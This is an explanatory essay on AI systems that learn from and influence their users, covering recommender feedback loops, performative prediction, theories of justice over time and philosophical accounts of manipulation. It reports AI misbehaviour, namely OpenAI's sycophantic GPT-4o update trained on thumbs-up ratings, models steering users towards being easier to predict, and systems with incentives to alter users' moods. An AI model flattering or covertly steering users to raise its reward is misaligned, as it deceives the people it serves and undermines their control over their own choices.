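# Whether AI systems that influence and learn from their users can be trusted to act justly over time

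## How can an AI system learn from its users and influence them at the same time?

Recommender systems, chatbots and AI assistants choose what to show or say to a particular person. A recommender system picks songs, videos or products from a large catalogue. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes answers, and an assistant may also search, draft or book something for its user. Operators adjust all of these systems using user signals, which are recorded user actions such as clicks, thumbs-ups and accepted suggestions. But what people click depends partly on what the system showed them, so the signals partly reflect the system's own earlier output. This cycle, in which a system's outputs change users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data the system learns from, is a feedback loop. Whether people can trust such systems to treat them justly depends a good deal on the loop's effects over months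 or years.

The part of the system that learns is the model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a listener's history into a score for each song, or a typed question into a reply. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the outputs fit recorded examples. For a recommender, the examples are mostly past plays and clicks, and the model learns to predict the next one.

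Chatbots usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning, which uses ratings of the model's responses instead of example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process (sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else). Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust its parameters to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward, and the training aims to maximize it. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A quality that no reward signal measures has no direct effect on this stage of training.

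### Three rounds with a music recommender

A listener might like folk and jazz equally and play about half the songs she is offered in each genre. Her music service fills a home screen with 20 songs and retrains on what she plays. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary.

In the first round, the music service knows little about the listener and offers her ten folk songs and ten jazz songs, with the folk songs by chance nearer the top. She plays six folk songs and four jazz songs. These plays already mix her taste with the effect of the list's order, because people pick from the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models this effect in simulated users by weighting each song's appeal by its rank raised to the power −0.8. A song in tenth place must then appeal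 more than six times as much as the song in first place to be chosen over it. The six and four may therefore come from liking, layout or luck, and the record of plays would look the same in each case.

The retrained model scores folk a little higher. A ranked list magnifies small differences in score because songs just below the cutoff do not appear, so the second screen holds 14 folk songs and six jazz songs. She plays half of each, seven folk and three jazz. Folk has gone from 60 to 70 percent of her plays, though her taste has not changed. An engineer with a log of what the screen showed could discover that her taste is the same by dividing plays by showings, which gives one half for both genres. A model that trains only on plays cannot make this calculation because it lacks the number of showings.

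By the third round the screen shows 16 folk songs and four jazz songs, and she plays eight of the folk songs and two of the jazz. Dividing plays by songs shown now relies on only four songs for jazz, and it gives no estimate for Finnish tango, which the service never showed her. A worse problem is that after weeks of folk she may really have come to prefer it. In that case her plays reflect her present taste correctly, but the service partly created that taste. The record of eight and two would be the same whether she always preferred folk, came to prefer it, or played what was there.

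The same loop occurs in live services. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the home page of YouTube Music, where the ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of showings and plays. The researchers tried the simplest remedy, raising the score of every new release. Showings of new releases rose sharply for the first few days, then returned to normal within a few more days. Other parts of the system had reacted to the many songs that nobody clicked, and the next training run lowered the boosted songs' scores because they had few plays per showing. Over two weeks, engagement with new releases did not measurably change.

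Correcting the model itself for screen position and device had a larger effect, raising engagement with tracks new to the listener by 4.7 percent. But engagement with songs released in the past week fell by 3.4 percent, because those songs had no history for the model to learn from. The engineers note that two weeks is too short to show how a listener's repertoire changes.

The older evidence on longer runs comes from a simulation in which Chaney and her colleagues gave 100 users fixed tastes and compared a recommender trained once with one retrained at every step. After a single training, the users' choices grew slightly more alike and then recovered. With repeated training, they stayed more alike than the users' tastes warranted under every method except random recommendation, without a matching gain in benefit to the users. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices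 had moved closest to their neighbours'. Because tastes could not change, exposure alone must have narrowed the choices. The size of the effect may differ for real listeners, who also hear music from friends and on the radio, which the simulation imitates only by mixing new items into the lists.

### Retraining, memory and the single conversation

Retraining on the signals of many users is the slowest way a system adapts and the one with the widest reach. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, though the developers of one coding assistant have shortened the cycle to about five hours. An update reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who never rate a response. Users can see very little of what changes. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update over two days that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward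 signal. The company had not announced it in advance because it expected the update to be subtle, but the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It was up to OpenAI to reverse the update, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. A user can change a setting to keep her own chats out of future training, but this doesn't protect her from the effects of other people's signals on the model she uses.

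Memory lets an assistant carry what it learns about one user from one conversation to the next. The assistant stores facts from past chats and adds the relevant ones to the input of later chats, while the model's parameters don't change. This is a form of personalisation, which means fitting answers to a user based on stored or inferred facts about them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the facts can come from past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says that what the assistant retains from past chats changes over time as the system revises what is useful to remember.

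The user can read and correct a summary of all this, and may see a list of contributing sources below an answer. OpenAI warns that neither is complete. Removing a memory is awkward, because the option "Don't mention this again" makes the fact come up less often but leaves the source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A temporary chat creates no memories.

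AI systems adjust to users fastest within a conversation. A chatbot's input includes the earlier messages, so a user who sounds annoyed or mentions that she is a nurse may get a different answer in the next reply. The model's parameters do not change, and the effect may end with the chat. She can scroll back and read most of what shaped the reply, except the operator's hidden instructions and anything supplied by memory. She can clear the effect by opening a new chat, with memory switched off if she wants a clean start.

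Information can pass from one of these channels to another. A user's remark can affect the assistant's next reply, later be saved as a preference and, if the training setting is on, may be used with millions of other remarks to train the next model. At each step it gets harder for the user to find the remark and take it back. The controls also act only on the assistant, so deleting a memory doesn't change an opinion the user has formed in the meantime.

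### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that a prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it.

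This puzzle predates machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast must equal the outcome it brings about.

A trained model is performatively stable if, after people have responded to it, retraining on the new data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The precise condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is how sharply the loss (the measure of prediction error) curves as the parameters change, and β is how much the slope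 of the loss changes when the data change.

Their example of a biased coin, adapted here to music, shows that a prediction can be stable and accurate partly because it has changed the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a second listener plays a folk song with probability ½ + μ + εθ and a jazz song with probability ½ − μ − εθ. Here μ is her own leaning towards folk, θ is the leaning towards folk in the model's predictions, and ε is how strongly those predictions influence her. Set μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.25. Without influence, she plays 60 percent of the folk songs she meets, which is the no-system baseline. The first model predicts 60 percent, and under its influence she plays 62.5 percent. The next predicts 62.5 percent, and she plays about 63.1 percent. The process settles at a stable point where θ = μ/(1 − ε), and she plays about 63.3 percent. The prediction is then exactly right, and data gathered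 while the model is in use cannot show it to be wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error, however. In the same example, the error is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), where the model predicts 70 percent and she plays 65. Although this prediction is too high, its average squared error is lower than at the stable point (0.230 against 0.232), because exaggerating her leaning has made her choices more lopsided and therefore easier to guess. A model can thus achieve a low error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning (fitting the model to people as they are) and steering (moving people to where they are easier to predict).

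In this theory, "optimal" means the least loss once people have responded. The calculation doesn't include whether the listener is better off at 60, 63.3 or 65 percent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) asks whether predictors that shape events and still match them are truly valuable, but it addresses the question through stability and optimality, which are both defined by loss. To make a model good for people, somebody has to define what is good for them and measure that as well.

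The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, however long it has been in use, but people's past experience affects how they behave. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, object that the usual designs for recommenders treat a viewer's preferences as fixed, and they offer a toy model in which a viewer's attention span changes. Each round, her attention span halves and then increases by the quality of the last video. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, watch time settles at 2. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, then to 0.75, and eventually settles at 0.5. A test that stopped after the first round would measure a loss of half the watch time, when the eventual loss is three quarters.

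### From one listener to a society

In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025), Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues extend the idea beyond music. They define coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they find it in social media, online shopping, navigation and text-writing AI. They acknowledge that librarians and advertisers influenced people's choices long before recommenders did. But they argue that recommenders are more pervasive and persuasive and leave a record of every suggestion and choice, and that retraining makes the cycle faster and the whole system more complex.

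AI systems can benefit each user and still harm users as a group. In 2017 navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Online shops that recommend what similar customers bought can widen the range of goods each person buys but narrow the range bought across all customers, because everyone's purchases spread towards the same popular products. Training text-writing models on text that other models wrote makes their language less varied.

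In this article, Pedreschi and colleagues propose a research programme and report no new measurements. They say that only a handful of studies follow the feedback loop between users and AI systems. Most available data record what users chose, but not what the system had recommended beforehand or how often it was retrained.

Another simulation suggests how a whole society might drift. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated rounds of music recommendation using a set of listening records, and found that most of the models reduced the share of local artists they recommended. In the long term, listeners in less represented countries such as Finland were the most affected. Such a loop can reduce the share of Finnish music recommended even if no Finnish listener wants less of it.

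This kind of drift may not affect the scores that operators watch. The few users who tried the April 2025 version of ChatGPT before its release seemed to like it, but OpenAI later admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of the system changes over time. A system can do well in every round by its operator's measures while the person or society it serves moves into a state nobody would have chosen. Their trajectory is the whole series of states they pass through while the system is in use. If a system both learns from people and influences them, can they trust it to act justly over the whole trajectory?

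## What would it mean for such a system to act justly?

Suppose a school gives every pupil a tutoring chatbot that explains lessons, sets exercises and keeps a record of the pupil's progress. After a year, the average mark has risen from 60 to 66. The explanations are accurate, the pupils like the chatbot, and most of them use it in the evening without being told to. It works by any measure its operator is likely to track, but that doesn't settle whether it acts justly. "Justly" could mean at least four things.

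Acting justly could mean distributing benefits and harms fairly among users. If an AI assistant raises pupils' average mark by six, every pupil may have gained six marks, or half may have gained 12 and the rest nothing. Harms matter too, since some pupils may come to rely on the assistant for every answer and lose the habit of working alone.

Acting justly also requires fair procedure. Suppose the assistant classifies a girl as weak at algebra in October, perhaps because she had flu, and starts setting her easier exercises. By spring, half of what the examination covers is still new to her. She has a claim to know what happened and why, and to have somebody put it right, even if the school's marks are perfectly equal.

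A pupil might also want freedom from another's unchecked power. The company behind the assistant can change overnight what the assistant praises, what it remembers and how hard it pushes. Even if the company uses this power kindly for years, political philosophers call such a relationship domination, because the pupils' treatment depends on the company's goodwill and nobody can step in if that goodwill ends.

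Legitimacy concerns whether the assistant should be deciding or persuading at all. A tutoring program that explains fractions raises few doubts. But it may not be entitled to choose who sits the harder examination paper, or to coax a hesitant fifteen-year-old into physics because the school is short of physicists, even if its judgement is good and its coaxing is honest.

In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) studies how social media, search engines and chatbots act as go-betweens and shape how people deal with one another. He thinks people can properly exercise power through these systems if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and rests with those who have the authority to use it. *New Draft*, a note from his research group, MINT Lab, adds a condition from another of his papers: reasonably competent members of the community must be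 able to find out whether the other conditions are met. Higher marks are a good purpose, but a good purpose meets only the first of these conditions. A parent who cannot find out why the assistant changed its approach in October has no way to know whether anyone misused it.

### Principles for a society, applied to software

Theories of justice mostly deal with constitutions, taxes and property. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the best-known modern example, mentions technology three times. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, tries to apply Rawls's theory to AI.

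Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, the way its main institutions fit together, assign rights and duties, and divide the gains from cooperation. Outside it, people may largely pursue their own aims. Gabriel argues that these institutions consist of interacting people and technology, and that AI now shapes several of them, including bail, welfare, credit and job advertising.

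He then finds that Rawls's two reasons for regulating an institution both apply to these AI systems. One is that small, individually acceptable choices can compound until some people are so badly off that they must accept whatever terms the powerful offer. Institutions have to counteract this drift, and automated decisions about credit or benefits now either help them do so or undo their efforts. The other reason is that an institution has a profound and pervasive effect on a person's chances in life.

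If a school used the tutoring assistant to sort pupils, the same principles would plausibly apply. The school would need a public reason for using it, one that people of different convictions could accept, so saving the vendor money would not be enough. It would also have to test the assistant beforehand and explain its performance in ordinary language. Gabriel suggests that the basic liberties may now include protection against invasive surveillance and manipulation of behaviour. Fair equality of opportunity means that pupils of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their parents earn. An assistant can violate this principle even if it marks identical answers identically, because pupils with a quiet room at home tend to hand in better answers.

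Rawls's strictest requirement is the difference principle, which permits inequalities in income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect only if they work to the greatest advantage of the worst-off. Gabriel reads it as a comparison between designs. Even if the weakest pupils do better than last year, the assistant fails this test if another design would have done more for them. The school also cannot make up for the shortfall with money afterwards, at least where the damage is to a child's self-respect.

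Gabriel is more cautious about systems outside the main institutions. He grants that recommenders may shape their users' preferences and even their character, but he is unsure whether they help keep a society's background conditions fair, and he calls the case for extending the principles to them somewhat inconclusive. He instead makes the weaker claims that public uses of AI must at least be compatible with just institutions, and that citizens have a right to a say in a technology with large enough effects. He also notes a tension in the theory between treating individuals consistently and securing similar results for groups. This tension arises for the tutor, since closing a gap between groups may require giving two pupils with the same marks different amounts of help.

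### Whether the system should be deciding at all

Gabriel's principles mostly govern how a system distributes things. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the question of legitimacy comes before questions of distribution. If police use face analysis to oppress people, making it equally accurate for every race does not address the objection, and debating its error rates may even make the practice seem more respectable.

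Barocas and colleagues point out that software usually replaces a bureaucracy, and that bureaucracies require written reasons and allow appeals precisely because nobody can see into an official's head. This is their reply to a common defence of automated decisions, that human minds are opaque too. These protections guard against arbitrary decisions. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, giving similar people different results, or because it lacks a good reason. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. Software is quite good at making decisions consistent, but it does not by itself ensure that there is a good reason for them.

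Where the stakes are high, they want decision makers to show that what the system predicts or maximizes matches goals that everyone affected can accept, that it is accurate in use, and that people can contest the result. The tutoring assistant has trouble with the first requirement because its target is the mark, while the school's goal is learning, and a tutor can raise marks by drilling only the parts of a subject that the test covers. Contesting a result can also fail because the form has no place for the relevant fact. In one automated system for allocating state-paid carers, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

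They do not ask for all this in every case. Banks use statistical models to spot stolen credit cards, and American law generally caps the customer's loss at $50, so legitimacy is hardly an issue. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only suggests the next exercise needs less justification than one that decides which exam each student takes. But the girl with flu never faced a large decision. Because the assistant was still using its data from October, it made six months of small decisions about her, each too trivial to appeal.

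In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are weak evidence of whether the institution using it is just. His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where courts began giving judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants, though within any one county the two groups saw similar increases. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban ones, which nobody could have found by examining the score.

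Good results on tests for bias can also distract from a worse fault. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but there is no independent evidence that the products can pick good workers. Journalists who tested one tool that rates applicants on video found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. Narayanan thinks such a tool demeans applicants even if it demeans every group equally.

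He still regards the statistics as useful diagnostics, and he credits public pressure over bias with real fixes, such as changes to the way Facebook targets advertisements. For the tutoring assistant, equal marks across groups would be a reason to search less hard for one kind of problem, but they would not show whether teachers had stopped reading the essays.

### From fair states to fair paths

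All of these tests could apply to a system on a single day. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that a system should not be judged on a single day. They start with the usual approach, in which engineers define fairness by a static measure that compares groups on one fixed set of data, such as equal approval rates, and then adjust the model until it meets that measure. This approach assumes that the people the model will be used on resemble the people in the data, and that one decision maker can be fair regardless of what other decision makers do.

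Both assumptions fail once a system is in use. In one economic model of lending, a rule that equalizes groups today can leave the weaker group worse off later. Fazelpour and colleagues also describe models that were trained on real computer science admissions data and had to admit men and women at equal rates without seeing anyone's gender. They did so by favouring subfields where women were already common, such as human-computer interaction. Women applying in the subfields with the fewest women lost out. Applicants also had a new reason to misstate their field, and if enough of them did so, the method would stop working.

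An employer's results also depend on what other employers do. In a simulated job market, some employers aimed for equal hiring rates and others did not, and applicants learned where people like them got jobs. The workforce became more segregated, and the employers who aimed for equal rates could end up with rates no more equal than the others', even while hiring far more people from the disadvantaged group. Judging fairness at a single point in time can also be too pessimistic. In another model, a temporary policy that considers group membership leads to lasting equality, which a group-blind policy can then maintain. Two situations with the same statistics may therefore need opposite remedies, but a target computed from those statistics would be the same for both.

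The obvious fix, predicting how people will respond and choosing the policy with the best predicted result, is unreliable according to the political theorist Jon Elster. In *Securities Against Misrule* (2013), a book about juries, assemblies and elections, he argues that people hold many plausible views of what a good outcome is, and social scientists offer many plausible theories of what causes what, with no clear way to choose among either. A politician who already knows what he wants can therefore pick a causal model that supports it and present the policy as the model's conclusion.

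Elster proposes judging the procedure instead. Designers of institutions should shield decision makers from self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias, and then "let the chips fall where they may". His main tools are ignorance, secrecy and publicity. A school board that followed him might set the assistant's rules without knowing which pupils they would affect, vote in secret so that the vendor could not reward members who voted its way, and publish the rules.

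Fazelpour and colleagues find much to admire in Elster's view but raise two objections. First, a good procedure sometimes produces a terrible result, so there must be a way to overrule it, and whoever overrules it has to anticipate and evaluate outcomes. Second, they doubt that Elster has dispensed with outcomes, because calling a habit of mind a bias means that it leads away from good decisions, which presupposes some idea of what a good decision is. *Securities Against Misrule, the new Jon Elster book* (2013), a review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised a similar worry that if we cannot compare outcomes, it is hard to see how we could compare procedures.

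The objection about overruling is weaker than it may seem. Fazelpour and colleagues concede that recognizing a disaster takes much less precise knowledge than fine-tuning a policy in advance, so Elster could let outcomes count only in decisions to overrule and keep most of his view. The objection about bias is harder for him to answer.

Their own proposal is to judge the trajectory, whose moral value they take to be more than the sum of its moments or the merit of the procedure behind it. They would look at its course over time, including the wrongs people suffer along the way. They would also ask how robust it is, meaning whether it still leads to a good outcome when conditions change. A hammer blow is a robust way to break a glass because it works almost wherever it lands, while a fingernail tap works only in exactly the right spot. Finally, they would examine how people have represented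 the trajectory, since whoever models a society chooses what to leave out.

### Two ways to equal marks

The tutoring assistant can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Half the school's pupils have a quiet place to study at home and average 70; the other half do not and average 50. The assistant works best when a teacher checks its work, but for two years the school can pay for only part of the checking it needs. Under a shared policy, both groups get some checking, and the pupils who are behind get more. Under a delayed policy, the pupils with a quiet place get nearly all the checking at first, because they finish their exercises and so produce cleaner user signals for improving the assistant. The other pupils get their turn later.

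| Average mark | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy, quiet place | 70 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Shared policy, no quiet place | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Delayed policy, quiet place | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Delayed policy, no quiet place | 50 | 52 | 66 | 80 |
| Whole school, either policy | 60 | 66 | 73 | 80 |

Both policies end with everyone at 80, and the school's average in any given year is the same under both, so neither a check for equal final marks nor a chart of the average would distinguish them. Only the shared policy seems just. The delayed one widens the gap from 20 marks to 28 before closing it, by using the pupils who were ahead as a source of data and making the others wait. Some of those who waited will have chosen their courses, or given up on mathematics, in the year when they averaged 52.

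One could tell the two policies apart without considering trajectories by adding up the gaps at the end of each year, which total 18 marks for the shared policy and 42 for the delayed one. But the delayed policy's marks could also result from a much less objectionable choice. Suppose nobody knew whether the new version would help struggling pupils or confuse them. The school tried it first on pupils who could withstand a bad term, explained this to all the parents, got their agreement, and was ready to stop. The marks would be the same, and so would the sum of the gaps. Fazelpour and colleagues compare such choices to clinical trials, which may leave some patients worse off today so that doctors can treat later patients better.

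Someone who defends adding could reply by giving consent and knowledge a value of their own and including them in the sum. Fazelpour and colleagues answer that there is no fixed period over which to add, because people can change course midway and what they learn changes the choices they will have. This is a good reply to someone who adds up only scores, but it is less clear that it defeats someone willing to include everything that matters.

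A simpler difference between the two policies is their robustness. If the money runs out after the second year, the school average is 73 under either policy, but the gap is six marks under the shared policy and 14 under the delayed one, because a delayed benefit depends on somebody still being there to deliver it. A cautious school might even prefer a plan that reliably brings everyone to 76 over one that reaches 80 only if nothing goes wrong.

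Planning for what may go wrong is awkward when it means planning for other people's wrongdoing. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine hiring software that must rank two applicants for a job serving racist customers. The better-qualified applicant belongs to the minority those customers despise. Ranking her lower because she will probably have a harder time makes the employer complicit in the racism. Ignoring the customers' racism may lead to poor appraisals for her, which will then count against her in later data. Fazelpour and colleagues don't resolve the case, and it is difficult to see what general rule could.

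The table records marks for two groups but leaves out how well pupils work when the assistant is switched off and whether any of them still read for pleasure. If it included these, even the shared policy might look bad. What the table should include depends partly on the school's aim. A school trying to repair past disadvantage needs facts about families that a school trying only to avoid new harm would not need.

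### Who chooses the path, and who can foresee it

Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general way to weigh losses to current pupils against gains to future ones. They recommend involving people with different perspectives and aims, which is sensible but doesn't settle who decides. At present, the designers often do. *Algorithms and the justification of power*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of Lazar's work, reports his concern that designers have gained the power to set society's direction, reducing people's ability to set it together.

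Narayanan would leave the choice to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. He gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods it reached. He thinks no definition of fairness can settle how much of this disparity Amazon should correct, because scholars can produce one to support almost any answer. He also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that officials cannot usefully rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by comparing actual policies. Parents would not have much to say if asked whether they prefer equality or progress, but most would have a view if shown the two policies in the table.

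Foresight is the harder problem. What happens in year 3 of the delayed policy is a forecast, and the specialists whom Fazelpour and colleagues cite consider such models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions change the predictions. Elster warns about shopping for a model, and a vendor that wants tidy data early will easily find a projection in which the other pupils catch up. Preferring robust policies reduces the dependence on forecasts, but someone must still decide which disturbances a policy should withstand, and Fazelpour and colleagues admit that there is no clear line. A school can foresee a budget cut, for example, but might not foresee a rival chatbot that does the homework.

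So it seems unlikely that anyone could certify a trajectory in advance. People can judge the part that has already happened and set conditions for continuing. The school board could decide before the start to change course if the gap ever exceeds 20 marks. The delayed policy would then fail at the end of its first year, but the pupils concerned would already have lost that year. This rule is in the spirit of Elster's approach, since the board adopts it before anyone has a reason to explain the gap away. Those who favour judging trajectories may need his approach more than they acknowledge.

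### The machine or the people behind it

On one view, only people are acting when the assistant holds the girl back. According to Lazar, a person's relationship with a bot so far reduces to relationships with the people who design or deploy it, though he adds that generative AI may one day change this. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a commentary on Lazar's lectures, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023) takes one of their main insights to be that choices made in designing and managing these systems are a form of governing. Jørgensen therefore holds those choices to the limits that apply to just government.

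There is also a practical argument for this answer. Barocas and colleagues warn that software spreads responsibility until a decision seems to come from no one. Saying "the assistant was unfair to her" can let a vendor, or a teacher who stopped checking, avoid blame.

The other answer is that the assistant's own conduct can be just or unjust. No engineer singled the girl out, and no teacher saw her exercises. Lazar describes algorithms as agents in a functional sense, because they detect changes and act on them. Narayanan imagines a "street-level algorithm", named after the caseworkers who apply a policy to the people in front of them. It would remember past dealings with a person, explain its decisions, adapt the policy to unforeseen cases or pass them to a human, and handle some appeals itself. In August 2025 he thought such systems were not close, and he listed sycophancy and manipulation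 among his concerns about the language models they would probably use. If one existed, people would naturally ask whether it had treated someone justly, as they would about a caseworker.

But a caseworker can also answer for what she did. Narayanan cites a related difference described by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein. In their account, an official who faces an unusual case may rethink what the policy is for, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, perhaps with great confidence, and changes only after feedback or new training.

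The two answers conflict less than they seem to. People call a verdict just or a tax unjust without blaming the verdict or the tax. Similarly, the four demands can set a standard for the assistant's behaviour while the company and the school are responsible for meeting it. They are responsible even when they foresaw nothing, because they chose to give children a system that would keep changing after they approved it.

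## When does influence become manipulation?

People can change each other without doing wrong. A good teacher changes what her pupils believe and sometimes what they enjoy, a doctor may frighten a patient into giving up cigarettes, and a friend may talk someone out of a bad business deal. A chatbot or recommender can also change its users without wronging them, so anyone who calls it manipulative has to point to something about how it changed them.

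Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and with coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Plenty of everyday influence is neither. Patients seem more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, discusses this as a possible nudge, a subtle influence intended to improve people's choices. Some defenders of nudges argue that because the surgeon has to mention one figure first, picking it deliberately is not manipulative. The designer of a video feed could make the same defence, since the clips have to come in some order. The entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to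 deliberately bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### Hidden influence, subverted reason and trickery

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Defining manipulation as covert explains why it threatens a person's control over her own life, since she can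 hardly examine or refuse an influence she has not noticed.

A teenager who wants a new phone asks for it at breakfast, in the car and again at bedtime, until his mother gives in. Many people would call this manipulative, even though nothing about it is hidden. Some philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden reply that the manipulator hides his intention rather than the influence itself, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend, but the mother knows exactly what her son intends.

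Another approach is to define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. If manipulation had to bypass reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing would qualify, because people who give in to guilt trips and flattery still think about what to do. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, and a clean shirt at an interview is poor evidence of how the applicant usually dresses, but neither seems manipulative.

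More recent accounts say that manipulation subverts reasoning. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo as intentionally exploiting a person's ability to act on reasons so that she responds to them badly. These accounts fit many cases well, but they leave open which reasons matter. A person can have a good self-interested reason to do something and a good moral reason not to, and an influence may track one but not the other.

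Robert Noggle gave a more specific account in a 1996 paper. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if the person focuses on something that matters little to their choice. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, so on this account he is a manipulator even if Othello suspects Iago of trying to influence him.

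Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) uses the term "influencer-centered" for Noggle's view, which applies the influencer's own standards. On that view, someone who sincerely passes on a mistaken belief is wrong but not manipulative. Others ask whether the attitude being encouraged is in fact faulty. The choice matters for chatbots because it is unclear whether they have any views of their own about what their users ought to believe.

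The teenager's case is also a problem for Noggle's account, since his mother need not believe or feel anything inappropriate. In a 2025 book, Noggle responds that pressure works by getting someone to act against her own better judgement, which is also a mistake, but one of choice rather than belief. The mother buys the phone even though she still thinks her son should not have it. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is unclear whether this explanation of pressure will convince people.

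Shlomo Cohen (2025) concludes that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation and that cases of it only resemble one another to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill more practically suggests finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. Applying this to an AI system requires knowing which features to look for.

### Four marks for a system without a manipulator

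*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) collects four such features from earlier work: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people even though no designer intended it. A model might learn to manipulate from novels and web pages in which people manipulate one another, or because training rewards it.

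Here, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what causes what. If one arrow runs from a feed's choice of posts to the user's mood, and another from her mood to later clicks, which training rewards, the feed has an incentive to alter her mood. It may still never do so, because it has too little data or the model is too simple. The incentive is stronger for a system that can influence people easily and is trained for results over a long period, since no recommender can get someone addicted with a single video.

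Covertness is a matter of degree. A user may not know how a system chooses, how developers trained it, or that it exists, and Carroll and colleagues cannot say which kind of ignorance matters most. They suggest that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The nagged mother seems to have been neither persuaded nor coerced. She has not agreed, but she can still say no, and Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, treats covertness more cautiously, as a good proxy that sometimes misleads.

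Deciding whether influence has harmed someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish because people change anyway. It also requires judging which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program which puts mathematics exercises in a useful order is supposed to change what students believe, and that people can ask for such influence.

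### Intent without a mind

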